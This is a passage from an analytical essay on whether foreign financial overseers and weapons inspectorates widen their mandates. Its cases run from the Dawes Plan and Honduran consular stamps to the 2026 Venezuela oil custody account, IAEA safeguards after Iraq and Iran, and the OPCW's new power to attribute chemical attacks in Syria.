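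In Germany, the overseer's role grew in practice. The Dawes Plan of 1924 set a schedule of reparations for the First World War and created an Agent General to receive the payments. He also chaired the committee that decided how much money could leave Germany without endangering its currency. Parker Gilbert, the American who held the post, had no veto over the ordinary German budget, but in October 1927 he sent the government a memorandum criticising the growth of public spending, which was soon published. The government still went ahead with a large pay rise for civil servants.

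Gilbert could argue that heavy spending threatened the payments he was responsible for, much as our customs receiver could argue for a border guard, but he went no further than criticism and advice. He also urged the creditor governments to fix a final sum for reparations and let Germany pay it without foreign supervision, which would abolish his own job. The Young Plan did so in 1930 and passed the remaining banking work to the new Bank for International Settlements. Some overseers evidently care less than others about keeping their jobs, perhaps especially those with a good career to return to at home.

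### Selling stamps in New York

Honduras borrowed in London and Paris between 1867 and 1870, and soon defaulted. By October 1925, compound interest had raised the debt to nearly £30 million. That month, Papers Past's *Settling an Old Debt* reported that Honduras would settle it by paying £1.2 million over thirty years, without interest.

An earlier draft, from 1923, would have required Honduras to pay the same sum in half the time. Dennis, the American diplomat in Honduras, reported in *The Chargé in Honduras (Dennis) to the Secretary of State* that the British consul pressed the Honduran president to sign it and dismissed a counterproposal. Dennis said he could not urge the president to accept without instructions from Washington. The president hoped to delay. The final terms cut each six-monthly payment from £40,000 to £20,000.

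To secure the payments, Honduras pledged a fee of 3 per cent on the consular invoices that accompanied goods shipped to the country. Exporters paid it by buying special stamps from the National City Bank of New York, as Erwin later described in *The Minister in Honduras (Erwin) to the Secretary of State*. The bank therefore had no reason to patrol a border or audit a ministry. Abad and Maurer, who call the fee an export tax, point out that such a scheme protected creditors at far less cost than intervention.

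The arrangement also had to raise only £40,000 a year, because creditors had given up about 96 per cent of what they claimed. A 3 per cent fee could raise that sum from about £1.33 million of imports. If creditors had insisted on the full £30 million, the stamps would have raised far too little, and the pressure for a customs receiver might have returned.

Honduras itself raised the fee, to 5 per cent in 1930 to pay for a railway and a dock, and to 8 per cent in 1942 to pay for the diplomatic and consular services. The bondholders' share stayed at 3 per cent. In October 1942 Honduras asked permission to suspend payments because wartime shipping problems had greatly reduced the income from the fee. The bank could do little about the lost income, because the fee could be collected only on goods that were shipped.

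Even this small pledge restricted what the government could do. During the war, contractors on the Inter-American Highway, which the United States was helping to pay for, warned that the fee might force them to stop work. The Honduran finance ministry offered to waive every other import charge, but said its contract with the bondholders prevented it from waiving this one. Erwin found it "rather incongruous" that two governments had to pay London bondholders to build a road.

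A loan agreement of September 1942 also allowed the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, to draw on the same consular fees as a last resort. The fees now secured a second debt, but the bank selling the stamps gained no power over Honduras. Scripoworld's *Honduras*, a collectors' catalogue, dates the final payment on the old bondholders' certificates to 1953.

### Foreign signatures in Liberia

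Liberia accepted a much more intrusive arrangement in 2005, after a long civil war. Donors believed that officials in the transitional government were stealing public money, so they pressed the government to sign the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). Foreign experts received the power to co-sign payments at the central bank and at state bodies such as the port and the airport, so neither they nor the Liberian managers could spend money alone.

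GEMAP also covered budgeting, procurement and auditing, so it started with broad powers, like the League's in Austria. Donors linked its end to Liberia's progress towards debt relief, and it wound down around 2010, the year that relief arrived. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's elected government, which took office in 2006, wanted the relief and largely cooperated. GEMAP's record supports only the fairly modest claim that foreigners can hold a veto over payments for several years and then give it up. It is harder to know whether a hostile government would have got the veto back so easily.

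### How memorable cases distort the picture

These cases rule out the claim that every overseer keeps expanding until it runs the country. They can't be used to estimate how often overseers expand, because they were chosen as examples of overseers that kept to their task. Studying only Egypt and the Dominican Republic would make expansion look more common than it is. Both are examples of selection bias, which arises when the way cases are chosen is related to the result.

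Few people want to write a book about an overseer that did routine work, such as a bank that sold stamps, so the literature can greatly overstate how often overseers expanded. Suppose there were thirty overseers, of which six expanded dramatically, and historians wrote ten books about each of those six and one about each of the others. Then 60 of the 84 books, or 71 per cent, would describe expansion, although only 20 per cent of the overseers had expanded dramatically.

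Better library coverage would not solve another problem, which is that a crisis can both bring in the overseer and separately cause the coup or invasion that follows. Countries seldom accept foreign control of their taxes when things are going well, and Reinhart and Trebesch find that in Greek history, political interference from abroad has grown after debt crises. A coup or invasion that follows an overseer's arrival therefore doesn't show that the overseer caused it.

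A fair test would start with every overseer appointed in some period, record each one's original mandate, and follow them all to the end. It would also need comparable countries without one. No historical study of debt control quite does this, but one at least starts from a full list of defaults.

### What bond prices can and can't show

Mitchener and Weidenmier examined 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Twelve led to supersanctions, their term for military pressure or foreign control of finances. In another six, private creditors took assets such as railways or land. Most of the defaults led to neither, although 16 of the 25 countries faced one or the other at least once.

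To estimate the effect on creditors, the study compared bonds issued before and after a supersanction. Suppose investors expect a new bond to do at least as well as a safe British government bond. If the new bond promises a return of *r* per cent, the British one pays *s* per cent, and a default would wipe out the whole investment, the highest chance of default they will accept is

p = (r − s) / (r + 100)

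A bond promising 8 per cent when the British bond pays 3 per cent implies a 5/108 chance of default, or about 4.6 per cent. The second, simpler measure in the table is the extra yield, in percentage points, that investors could get on the country's existing bonds over British ones.

| Country | Chance of total default, before | After | Extra yield, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 4.8% | 2.1% | 29.2 | 7.7 |
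| Egypt | 4.4% | 0.6% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Greece | 3.1% | 1.1% | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| Guatemala | – | – | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Nicaragua | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Ottoman Empire | 4.9% | 1.7% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Venezuela | – | – | 16.3 | 2.8 |

Mitchener and Weidenmier report that default risk fell by 63 per cent on average. A simple average of the five countries in the table gives about 56 per cent. The default estimates rest on 25 bonds issued before the sanctions and 17 issued afterwards. The fall in the extra yield remained significant after the researchers allowed for changes in Chile, which had kept paying its debts. Countries were in default 47 per cent of the time before a supersanction and almost none of the time afterwards.

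The study's main weakness is that it lacks a comparison with what would have happened without sanctions. Sanctions tended to come when a country's credit was at its worst, so some recovery was likely anyway. They also often came with a debt settlement. The Ottoman decree of 1881, for example, also reduced the debt, which should have reassured investors regardless of who collected the salt tax. According to the study, countries might have reformed on their own, but this was unlikely because most of them had defaulted repeatedly.

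None of this measures scope creep. Three of the seven countries in the table had no overseer. Costa Rica and Guatemala faced only threats, and Venezuela faced a naval blockade. For the other four, the study records when foreign control began and ended but not what the overseers were allowed to do. Scope creep could even raise bond prices, because a lender may feel safer when a debt office takes over the whole budget.

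The study's list does allow a rough count of how often creditor powers went on to take over. Eight defaulters came under some form of foreign financial administration. Four later lost their independence or came under foreign occupation:

- Tunis and Morocco became French protectorates.
- Britain occupied Egypt.
- The United States took over the Dominican Republic in 1916, after the study ends.

Greece, Serbia, Liberia and the Ottoman Empire did not lose their sovereignty to creditors, but the other half of the countries studied did. Mitchener and Weidenmier note, however, that creditor governments usually acted where they had strategic or military interests, and those interests could lead to a takeover even without a debt office. The number of cases is also unsettled, since Queralt counted thirteen receiverships in almost the same years.

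The evidence is better on one narrower power, control over printing money. Morys's *The gold standard, fiscal dominance and financial supervision in Greece* covers four South-East European countries from 1841 to 1939. Their treasuries usually got the central bank to create the money they needed. This stopped only under foreign supervision, and only then could the central banks stabilise their exchange rates. In Greece, supervision was politically acceptable because people at the time thought it made staying on the gold standard more likely.

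This need not contradict Schönhärl's picture of powerless commissioners, because their power depended on the task. The commission could use surplus revenue it already held to destroy banknotes, but stopping salt smugglers required honest officials along the whole Greek coast, and it could only ask for them.

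## Does holding a country's money become control over its spending?

A custodian already holds the money, so it doesn't need the coastguards that the Greek commissioners asked for. The difficulty comes when the host asks for its money, because somebody has to decide which requests to accept and somebody has to check afterwards what happened to the money.

### Iraq's two accounts and Chad's pipeline

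The United Nations banned Iraq's oil exports after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could sell oil again if the buyers paid into a UN account. Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers, but a committee of Security Council members could hold up a contract if the goods might have a military use.

The Council expanded the programme through a series of amendments. It first limited sales to $2 billion every six months, raised the limit in 1998 and dropped it in 1999. It also allowed more kinds of goods, including spare parts for the oil industry, and in 2002 it stopped reviewing most civilian goods. Meanwhile, the committee watched for weapons much more closely than for inflated prices, and Iraq took secret payments from the companies it chose to trade with. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, put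 this illicit income at about $1.8 billion.

After the invasion of 2003, Iraq's oil money went into the Development Fund for Iraq at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The American-led occupation authority decided how to spend it. A board from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and an Arab development fund oversaw the audits but could not block payments. Its auditors, initially from the accounting firm KPMG, found that nobody was properly metering the oil. Semafor's *Rubio says Venezuela will submit its budgets to the US* (2026) reports that the United States lost track of $8.7 billion from the fund. The missing records don't show that anyone stole the whole sum.

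An Iraqi government took over the spending in 2004, and the board's work ended in 2011. American custody shrank to outside auditing and then ended, at least on paper. But Iraq still kept its oil revenue in New York, and in 2020 American officials reportedly warned that it could lose access to the account if it expelled American troops. A foreign government that holds a country's money can keep leverage over that country even after its formal control has ended.

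Chad had more control over its own arrangement. The World Bank helped finance a pipeline through Cameroon on condition that Chad pass a law on how it would spend the oil money. The oil companies paid into an account in London. Chad set aside 10 per cent for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as health and education, and a committee of Chadian officials and civil society representatives approved the spending. Around the start of 2006, facing rebels and short of cash, Chad abolished the savings fund and added security to its list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans, and the account was frozen. Chad threatened to stop oil production, and the two sides compromised. By 2008 oil prices were high, so Chad could manage without the Bank. It repaid the Bank early that year, and the arrangement ended.

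| Account | Who pays in | Who asks for money | Who approves | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-for-Food | Buyers of Iraqi oil | Iraq, through supply contracts | UN staff and a Security Council committee | UN auditors, then the Volcker inquiry |
| Development Fund for Iraq, to mid-2004 | Mainly buyers of Iraqi oil | Iraqi ministries and the occupation authority | The occupation authority | Accounting firms reporting to an international board |
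| Chad's oil account | Oil companies | Chadian ministries | A Chadian committee, under a law agreed with the World Bank | Outside auditors and the same committee |
| Venezuela Custody Account | Buyers licensed by the US Treasury | Venezuela's central bank | The US State Department | KPMG, hired by the State Department |

### A short-term account for Venezuela

American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with American backing, and the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) says the details of the two governments' energy deal were still secret in August. It also cites a report that President Trump threatened Rodríguez with a fate worse than Maduro's if she did not cooperate, so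 her agreement is weak evidence that Venezuela consented freely.

On 9 January Trump signed Executive Order 14373, *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (Federal Register, 2026). The order declares that the money belongs to Venezuela and that the United States holds it "solely in a custodial and governmental capacity". But it lets the US Secretary of State decide what the money is for, and the Treasury must follow his instructions. It also bars creditors from seizing the money, which mattered because Venezuela's government and its state oil company, PDVSA, may together owe $240 billion abroad. President Bush protected Iraq's fund with a similar order in 2003.

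Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a more limited arrangement to the Senate on 28 January. According to a transcript of CNN's *The Situation Room* (2026), he said he was talking only about "the revenues from the sanctioned oil". Venezuela would submit budget requests, and an audit would check how it had spent the money. Caracas Chronicles' *Takeaways from Marco Rubio's Venezuela Assessment* (2026) quotes him: "This is not gonna be the permanent mechanism". The Independent's *Rubio details how the Trump administration will control Venezuela's oil money* reported that he also told the senators, "We only control the dispersal of the money, we don't control the actual money". But control of the dispersal is what matters to a government that has police officers to pay.

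The first sales brought in $500 million, which went to an account in Qatar. By the time of the hearing, $300 million had gone on to Venezuela. Rubio explained that creditors would immediately have seized any money that touched an American bank, according to Latin Times. The account moved to Citibank in New York at the end of January, according to Infobae's Spanish-language New York Times article *EE. UU. captó 12 millardos de dólares de ingresos petroleros de Venezuela* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright later confirmed the move and said the new account was in PDVSA's name, E&E News' *US putting Venezuelan oil proceeds into Treasury account* reported.

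### Who decides what Venezuela may spend?

A company that wants to buy Venezuelan oil needs a licence from the US Treasury, and American officials check it for sanctions violations and money laundering. It then pays into the account. Venezuela's central bank requests money on behalf of the interim government. Voice of America reports that the State Department checks each request against a list of permitted and prohibited spending agreed by the two governments, and that the Treasury then makes the payment. Payments to Iran or China, for example, are prohibited.

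American officials have discretion even before any money arrives, because they choose the buyers. At first they allowed only two trading companies, Trafigura and Vitol, to sell the oil. Rubio called this a "short-term fix", but the two companies still accounted for 61 per cent of deposits by the end of September. Reuters reported that a Vitol trader's ties to Vice President JD Vance had helped the company get its licence, according to Cyprus Mail's *US handled $12 billion of Venezuela’s oil revenues, report says* (2026).

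They also have discretion over each release. The Treasury told Congress in April that it paid only after Venezuela gave "appropriate commitments" to use the money for approved purposes. That reply appears in a letter from the Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority on the House's main investigative committee. In August the Democrats asked how far American officials could refuse spending and who would settle a dispute. The executive order offers Venezuela little help because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

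American control becomes much weaker once the dollars leave the account. Almost all of them go to auctions at which Venezuelan commercial banks sell dollars for bolívars, the local currency. Suppose the State Department approves the sale of $1 million from the account. At the official rate for 16 November, buyers would pay about 914 million bolívars. A food company might use the dollars to import maize, and the government might use some of the bolívars to pay teachers without the department approving each salary.

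Venezuela also has other income, which Rubio excluded from the arrangement in January, and much of the country's gold still goes to the Middle East through informal channels. If the State Department refused to pay for something, the government might be able to pay for it with other money and use the released dollars elsewhere. The list therefore controls what this money pays for, but not everything the government does.

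But the auctions do give Washington influence over the value of Venezuela's currency. The consultancy Ecoanalítica estimates that the supply of foreign currency in Venezuela has tripled since 2025, and The Rio Times' *US-Run Account Props Up Venezuela's Bolívar* (2026) points out that much of the dollar supply now depends on American decisions. Even if the State Department never rejected a request, a delay of a few weeks in supplying dollars could weaken the bolívar and raise the price of imported food. Prices were already on course to rise by almost 300 per cent in 2026.

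### What KPMG counted

The State Department published a KPMG report on the account on 12 November. It covers 3 January to 30 September, when about $12.26 billion came in and $12.11 billion went out. About $169 million remained, including interest.

Oil, gas and petroleum products brought in more than $12.1 billion. Gold added $108 million, fertiliser $24.6 million and other minerals $22 million, which together made up about 1.3 per cent of the deposits.

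About $133 million went directly to suppliers and foreign creditors. HeadTopics' *US returns $12.26 billion in Venezuelan oil proceeds to Venezuela* lists $5 million for an American law firm, nearly $24 million for dialysis and coal-mining equipment, and $8.7 million for old vaccine debts. American approval came closest to control over particular purchases in these direct payments, which were about 1 per cent of the money that went out. Nearly all the rest went to the currency auctions.

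The figures address one of the critics' main complaints. In July, International Business Times UK's *Trump Faces Scrutiny Over $13B in Venezuelan Oil Cash* reported that outsiders could trace only $300 million of about $13 billion to Caracas. Trump added to the concern that month when, asked where the money was going, he said that the United States had paid for the cost of Venezuela "many, many times over" and that the money could "go to the military". If KPMG's figures are right, very little was left in the account to pay American costs.

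Even if the account passes on every dollar it receives, its custodian, the United States, may still profit from separate contracts. In October a Venezuelan oil producer, NABEP, began shipping oil under a deal that gives the American government 35 per cent of its shares and a fifth of its output at below-market prices.

KPMG's report also leaves out much that an outsider would need to judge the arrangement. The public version hides the names of all twenty depositors. The economist Francisco Monaldi complains in ABC Color's *Los cinco grandes interrogantes sobre los recursos venezolanos custodiados por EE.UU* (2026) that nobody knows how many barrels the deposits represent or what price the buyers paid. The auditors of Iraq's fund had a similar problem when they lacked proper meters. The report also does not identify the final buyers of the auctioned dollars, and Monaldi asks what exchange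 rate they paid and who profited.

Some experts multiply independent estimates of Venezuela's exports by the reported oil price and get about $8 billion more than the account received. Monaldi offers several innocent explanations. Chevron, for instance, deposits only what it owes the Venezuelan state. Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol have taken oil as repayment of debts from a gas project, and Venezuela may have swapped some oil for American diluents. KPMG's total therefore should not be read as Venezuela's whole oil income, and the gap is not evidence of theft.

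### From an audit to "monitoring"

In January Rubio promised the Senate an audit that Venezuela would pay for. He had not yet chosen an auditor and mentioned the US Export-Import Bank as one possibility. In April a State Department official told Congress that KPMG would carry out quarterly audits. By 14 July the same official was describing KPMG's work as "monitoring".

The contract never matched the promise of an audit, although it may look as if the State Department weakened the audit between April and July. The State Department's *Sole Source Justification* (2026), a notice dated 14 April, says KPMG would provide "advisory and operational support". KPMG's tasks included reviewing, controlling and tracing the revenue. In the November report, KPMG describes itself as assisting the State Department and doesn't call itself an auditor.

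The difference matters because an auditor should not have to judge its own work. KPMG helps run the controls on the account and answers to the department that approves the payments. Iraq's board in 2003 was slow and could not block payments, but it included institutions that did not answer to the occupying governments. Democrats in Congress have introduced bills that would bring in the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. Their party won control of Congress in the November elections, and several aides told the New York Times they would keep pressing for answers.

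### The case for the account and the case against it

The State Department argues that the money reaches Venezuela quickly, pays for public services and steadies the economy. An official said the report showed that "the process is working", and the department says it knows of no payments to prohibited organisations or for prohibited purposes. The speed of the payments partly supports the claim that the United States is acting as a custodian. A government that wanted to keep Venezuela's money, or to ration it as a punishment, would probably have left more than 1 per cent in the account.

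Monaldi complains about the account's secrecy but thinks it is much better than what it replaced. Under Maduro, he says, Venezuela sold oil at a steep discount on a black market in China and laundered the proceeds back through cryptocurrency, while middlemen took large commissions. He wants far more transparency now and thinks Venezuelan institutions should take over once the country is a democracy again.

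Some critics object to the whole arrangement. Senator Chris Murphy told Rubio, "You are taking their oil at gunpoint". His objection is to how the United States got control of the oil, so good bookkeeping cannot answer it. Others accept temporary outside control but doubt that it will achieve anything. Roxanna Vigil, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, writes in *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* that without accountability or a plan for democracy, the United States risks entrenching a corrupt successor to Maduro's government.

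Caracas Chronicles' *Dear Viceroy* predicted early on that American officials would be unable to audit Venezuelan spending from abroad and would learn to look away. The auctions fit that prediction fairly well. Rodríguez says 99 of every 100 dollars go to public salaries and pensions, but that is her government's own account. Washington can have too much say over whether Venezuela gets its dollars and still know very little about who ends up with them.

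### Has the American role widened?

The answer depends partly on which statement of the mandate is the starting point. Rubio spoke of sanctioned oil, and a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the money as oil revenue and receipts from diluents. By those statements, the account's scope expanded when it began to take money from gold and other minerals. In March the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, announced that Trafigura would buy up to $100 million of Venezuelan gold, and the Treasury licensed more gold dealings in April. But the executive order had covered the sale of "natural resources", which include gold, from the start. Fertiliser fits that term less clearly because it is manufactured, although Venezuela makes some of its fertiliser from natural gas.

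The account has also lasted longer than Rubio's language suggested. On 23 November, almost ten months after he called it an interim step, buyers were still paying into Treasury accounts, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (2026). The order sets no deadline, but it rests on a national emergency, which American law ends after a year unless the president renews it. The first renewal is due by 9 January 2027. Presidents usually renew such emergencies, and many of the sanctions still rest on the emergency over Venezuela that President Obama declared in 2015.

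There is less evidence that American powers have grown. The Secretary of State could decide the purpose of every payment from the first day, so there was little power left to add. The political aims were also there from the start. According to the order, the money supports American efforts against illegal migration, drug trafficking and Iran. Rubio spoke openly in January of the leverage that control over sanctioned goods gave the United States. No published evidence shows that officials have withheld a payment to win a concession, but the threat of withholding one could be enough.

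Scope creep in the strict sense has been modest so far. The Venezuela Custody Account began with a broad mandate that officials described as narrow, and most of its apparent growth comes from the difference between the mandate and that description. This conclusion could change if the governments published their agreement and the list of permitted spending. Those documents may set limits that American officials have since exceeded, or they may allow much more than anyone has admitted.

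In Venezuela, the American government wrote the mandate, holds the money and decides whether the arrangement continues, so the usual account of an overseer escaping a distant principal's control does not fit well. Only Congress and the American courts are outside that chain of control, and the order is meant to keep the courts away from the money. Chad's government could break its arrangement because it controlled the law and could repay the lender. Rodríguez's government has neither advantage while American sanctions determine who may buy Venezuela's oil.

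### The Board of Peace

The Board of Peace had a wider purpose than its UN mandate almost from the start. In November 2025 the UN Security Council welcomed the Board, which Trump chairs, as a temporary administration for Gaza. The Council asked it to coordinate reconstruction and the money for it, and to report back every six months. The mandate ends on 31 December 2027 unless it is renewed.

The Board's founding members signed its charter in Davos in January 2026. The charter tasks the Board with promoting stability and peace in areas that conflict affects or threatens, which could include much of the world, and does not mention Gaza. It names Trump as chairman and requires his approval for the members' decisions. It also has its own sunset clause, under which the Board dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it. Both sunset clauses therefore take effect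 at the end of 2027, but Trump can extend the charter without asking the Security Council.

The Board's founders wrote a purpose extending beyond Gaza into its charter about two months after the Council had approved a narrower one, rather than expanding its work task by task. The Council's authorisation still covers only Gaza, so the Board would need another legal basis, such as a government's consent, to run anything elsewhere. But the organisation would not automatically end with its UN mandate, and governments that gave it money or staff for Gaza could find themselves supporting a body with much broader aims.

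## Have nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors widened their mandates?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gained considerable powers since 1991, and so have the inspectors who investigate chemical weapons. Both have found that a wider mandate is of little use in a country that keeps them out. Arms inspectors visit, measure and report, and governments decide how to respond. The inspectors hold none of a country's money and can rarely stop it from doing anything. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a body modelled on the agency.

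### Counting declared uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Safeguards apply to this material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons.

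Most of the work is bookkeeping. The country declares what it holds, and inspectors check the accounts, weigh and sample the material, and put seals and cameras on the stores. At the end of each period they work out how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 400 and ships 350. It should have 950 left. If inspectors measure 944, six kilograms are unaccounted for. Small weighing errors might explain the gap, so inspectors compare it with the error they would expect and with the amount a country would need for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency puts that amount at 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

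This calculation can only reveal the loss of material that once appeared in the accounts, so it cannot detect material from a second plant that the country never declared.

### What Iraq left out of its accounts

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency had found no diversion of nuclear material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. In a text reprinted by Iran Watch, the agency conceded that it had until then focused mainly on what states declared.

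The International Atomic Energy Agency at first relied on powers it already had. Its standard safeguards agreement allows special inspections when ordinary ones leave doubts, and in 1993 the agency demanded one at two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Officials also drew up a list of new measures, known as Programme 93+2, and split it in two. According to the IAEA, existing agreements already allowed the measures in the first part, which included asking for design information earlier, using satellite images and taking environmental samples. Sampling can be as simple as wiping a wall with a cloth, because a few specks of dust may show that somebody has enriched uranium in the room. The second part needed new legal authority, which the agency sought through the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

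Under the Additional Protocol, a country reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, among the things a country must report. Governments must also submit their general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors may ask to enter places that hold no declared material, to check for undeclared material or to settle a question about the declarations. They normally give 24 hours' notice.

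These changes greatly expanded the agency's tasks and powers, and the number of places it could enter. But its purpose hardly changed, because the standard agreement had always covered all nuclear material, including anything a country hid, and the agency's method had failed to serve that purpose. The agency asked for the powers it lacked, unlike the IMF, which Joseph Gold criticised for treating a purpose as a grant of power.

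The International Atomic Energy Agency had to ask each country separately to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors could approve a model text, as it did in 1997, but could not add obligations to a treaty that a state had already signed. Brazil, which enriches uranium, was still refusing the protocol more than twenty years later. Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it, but applied it until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers.

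### The dispute over the "state-level" approach

The International Atomic Energy Agency also changed how it decides where to send inspectors. It had traditionally set the number of visits by the type and amount of nuclear material at each plant, so countries with large civil industries, such as Japan and Canada, took up much of its time. Under the state-level approach, staff look at the country as a whole. They work out how it could make a bomb and concentrate on the steps it would find hardest to hide. They can draw on trade records, satellite images and information from other governments.

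Russia led the objections from 2012, fearing that staff would judge countries by their politics and that rival intelligence services would steer the inspectors. The agency's director general answered with one paper in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014, promising in the second that the approach would create no new rights for the agency and no new obligations for states. The Board took note of the second paper, and the approach continued.

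If the agency has kept that promise, its formal powers have not grown. Its staff, however, have more discretion than they did when a fixed table set how often they visited each reactor. The IMF's staff gained similar discretion when they could decide which missed conditions mattered. But a fixed table is predictable, which also helps a government that wants to cheat.

### Locked out of Iran

Iran had already narrowed the International Atomic Energy Agency's access in 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, although Israeli leaders had threatened such strikes for years.

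Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the same nuclear sites came under attack again.

Since then the agency has had very little access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but nowhere else. That month the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a report of 13 November the director general, Rafael Grossi, suggested gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits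 to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry says the country has never stopped meeting its obligations.

The agency therefore cannot do the basic task in its 1970s agreement with Iran. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much is left or where it is, though that is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the Israeli attack began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

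Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Satellite images can support that finding, but they can't measure how much uranium is in a tunnel. The agency can still observe some of what happens in Iran through the measures added after 1991, but its older and narrower work of counting nuclear material there has stopped.

### From "whether" to "who"

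The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare and destroy their chemical weapons. It also investigates reports that such weapons have been used. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, which began in 2014, only had to establish whether an attack had taken place. As Al-Bab (2020) noted, it was not supposed to say who was responsible.

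In 2015 the Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, which for two years had the job of identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed its renewal, as VOA reported. The OPCW's fact-finders could still confirm that an attack had happened, but no international inspectorate could name who was responsible.

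Eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, called a special session of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members in June 2018. A British proposal tasked the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, with identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that members adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, after defeating five amendments. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*.

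The convention requires a two-thirds majority of the votes cast for or against. The proposal won 77 per cent of those votes, but its supporters made up only about 42 per cent of the 193 members. Its opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria.

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation argued that the convention gave none of the OPCW's bodies a mandate to assign blame, and that only a formal amendment could add one. Russia could have blocked an amendment by voting against it. He also argued that assigning blame was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states. Iran made a similar legal argument. Syria gave eight reasons for voting no, including a claim that the sponsors had used threats and intimidation.

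Supporters relied on other parts of the convention. The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, cites the members' duty to promote the convention's "object and purpose". Gold's objection to the IMF applies to this argument too. The decision also cites a more specific rule that inspectors must include in their report any information they find that might identify a weapon's origin. That rule gives supporters a better case, although reporting a clue found in a sample is a smaller task than setting out to find the culprit.

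Kalamanov's claim that the vote imposed new obligations on members is weaker. The OPCW (2026) states that its investigators are not a court, cannot make a final finding that a state broke the convention, and cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. Naming an attacker is also different from punishing one, though it can lead to punishment, as in 2021, when the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

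Opponents of the decision tried to block its funding. In October 2018 the draft budget, which included funds for the new work, won 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds it needed. The full membership passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27. Members also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how the decision would be carried out.

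### What the investigators found

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It has published five reports on seven attacks.

| Report | Attack | Weapon | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
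| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

Douma was the deadliest of these attacks. A helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

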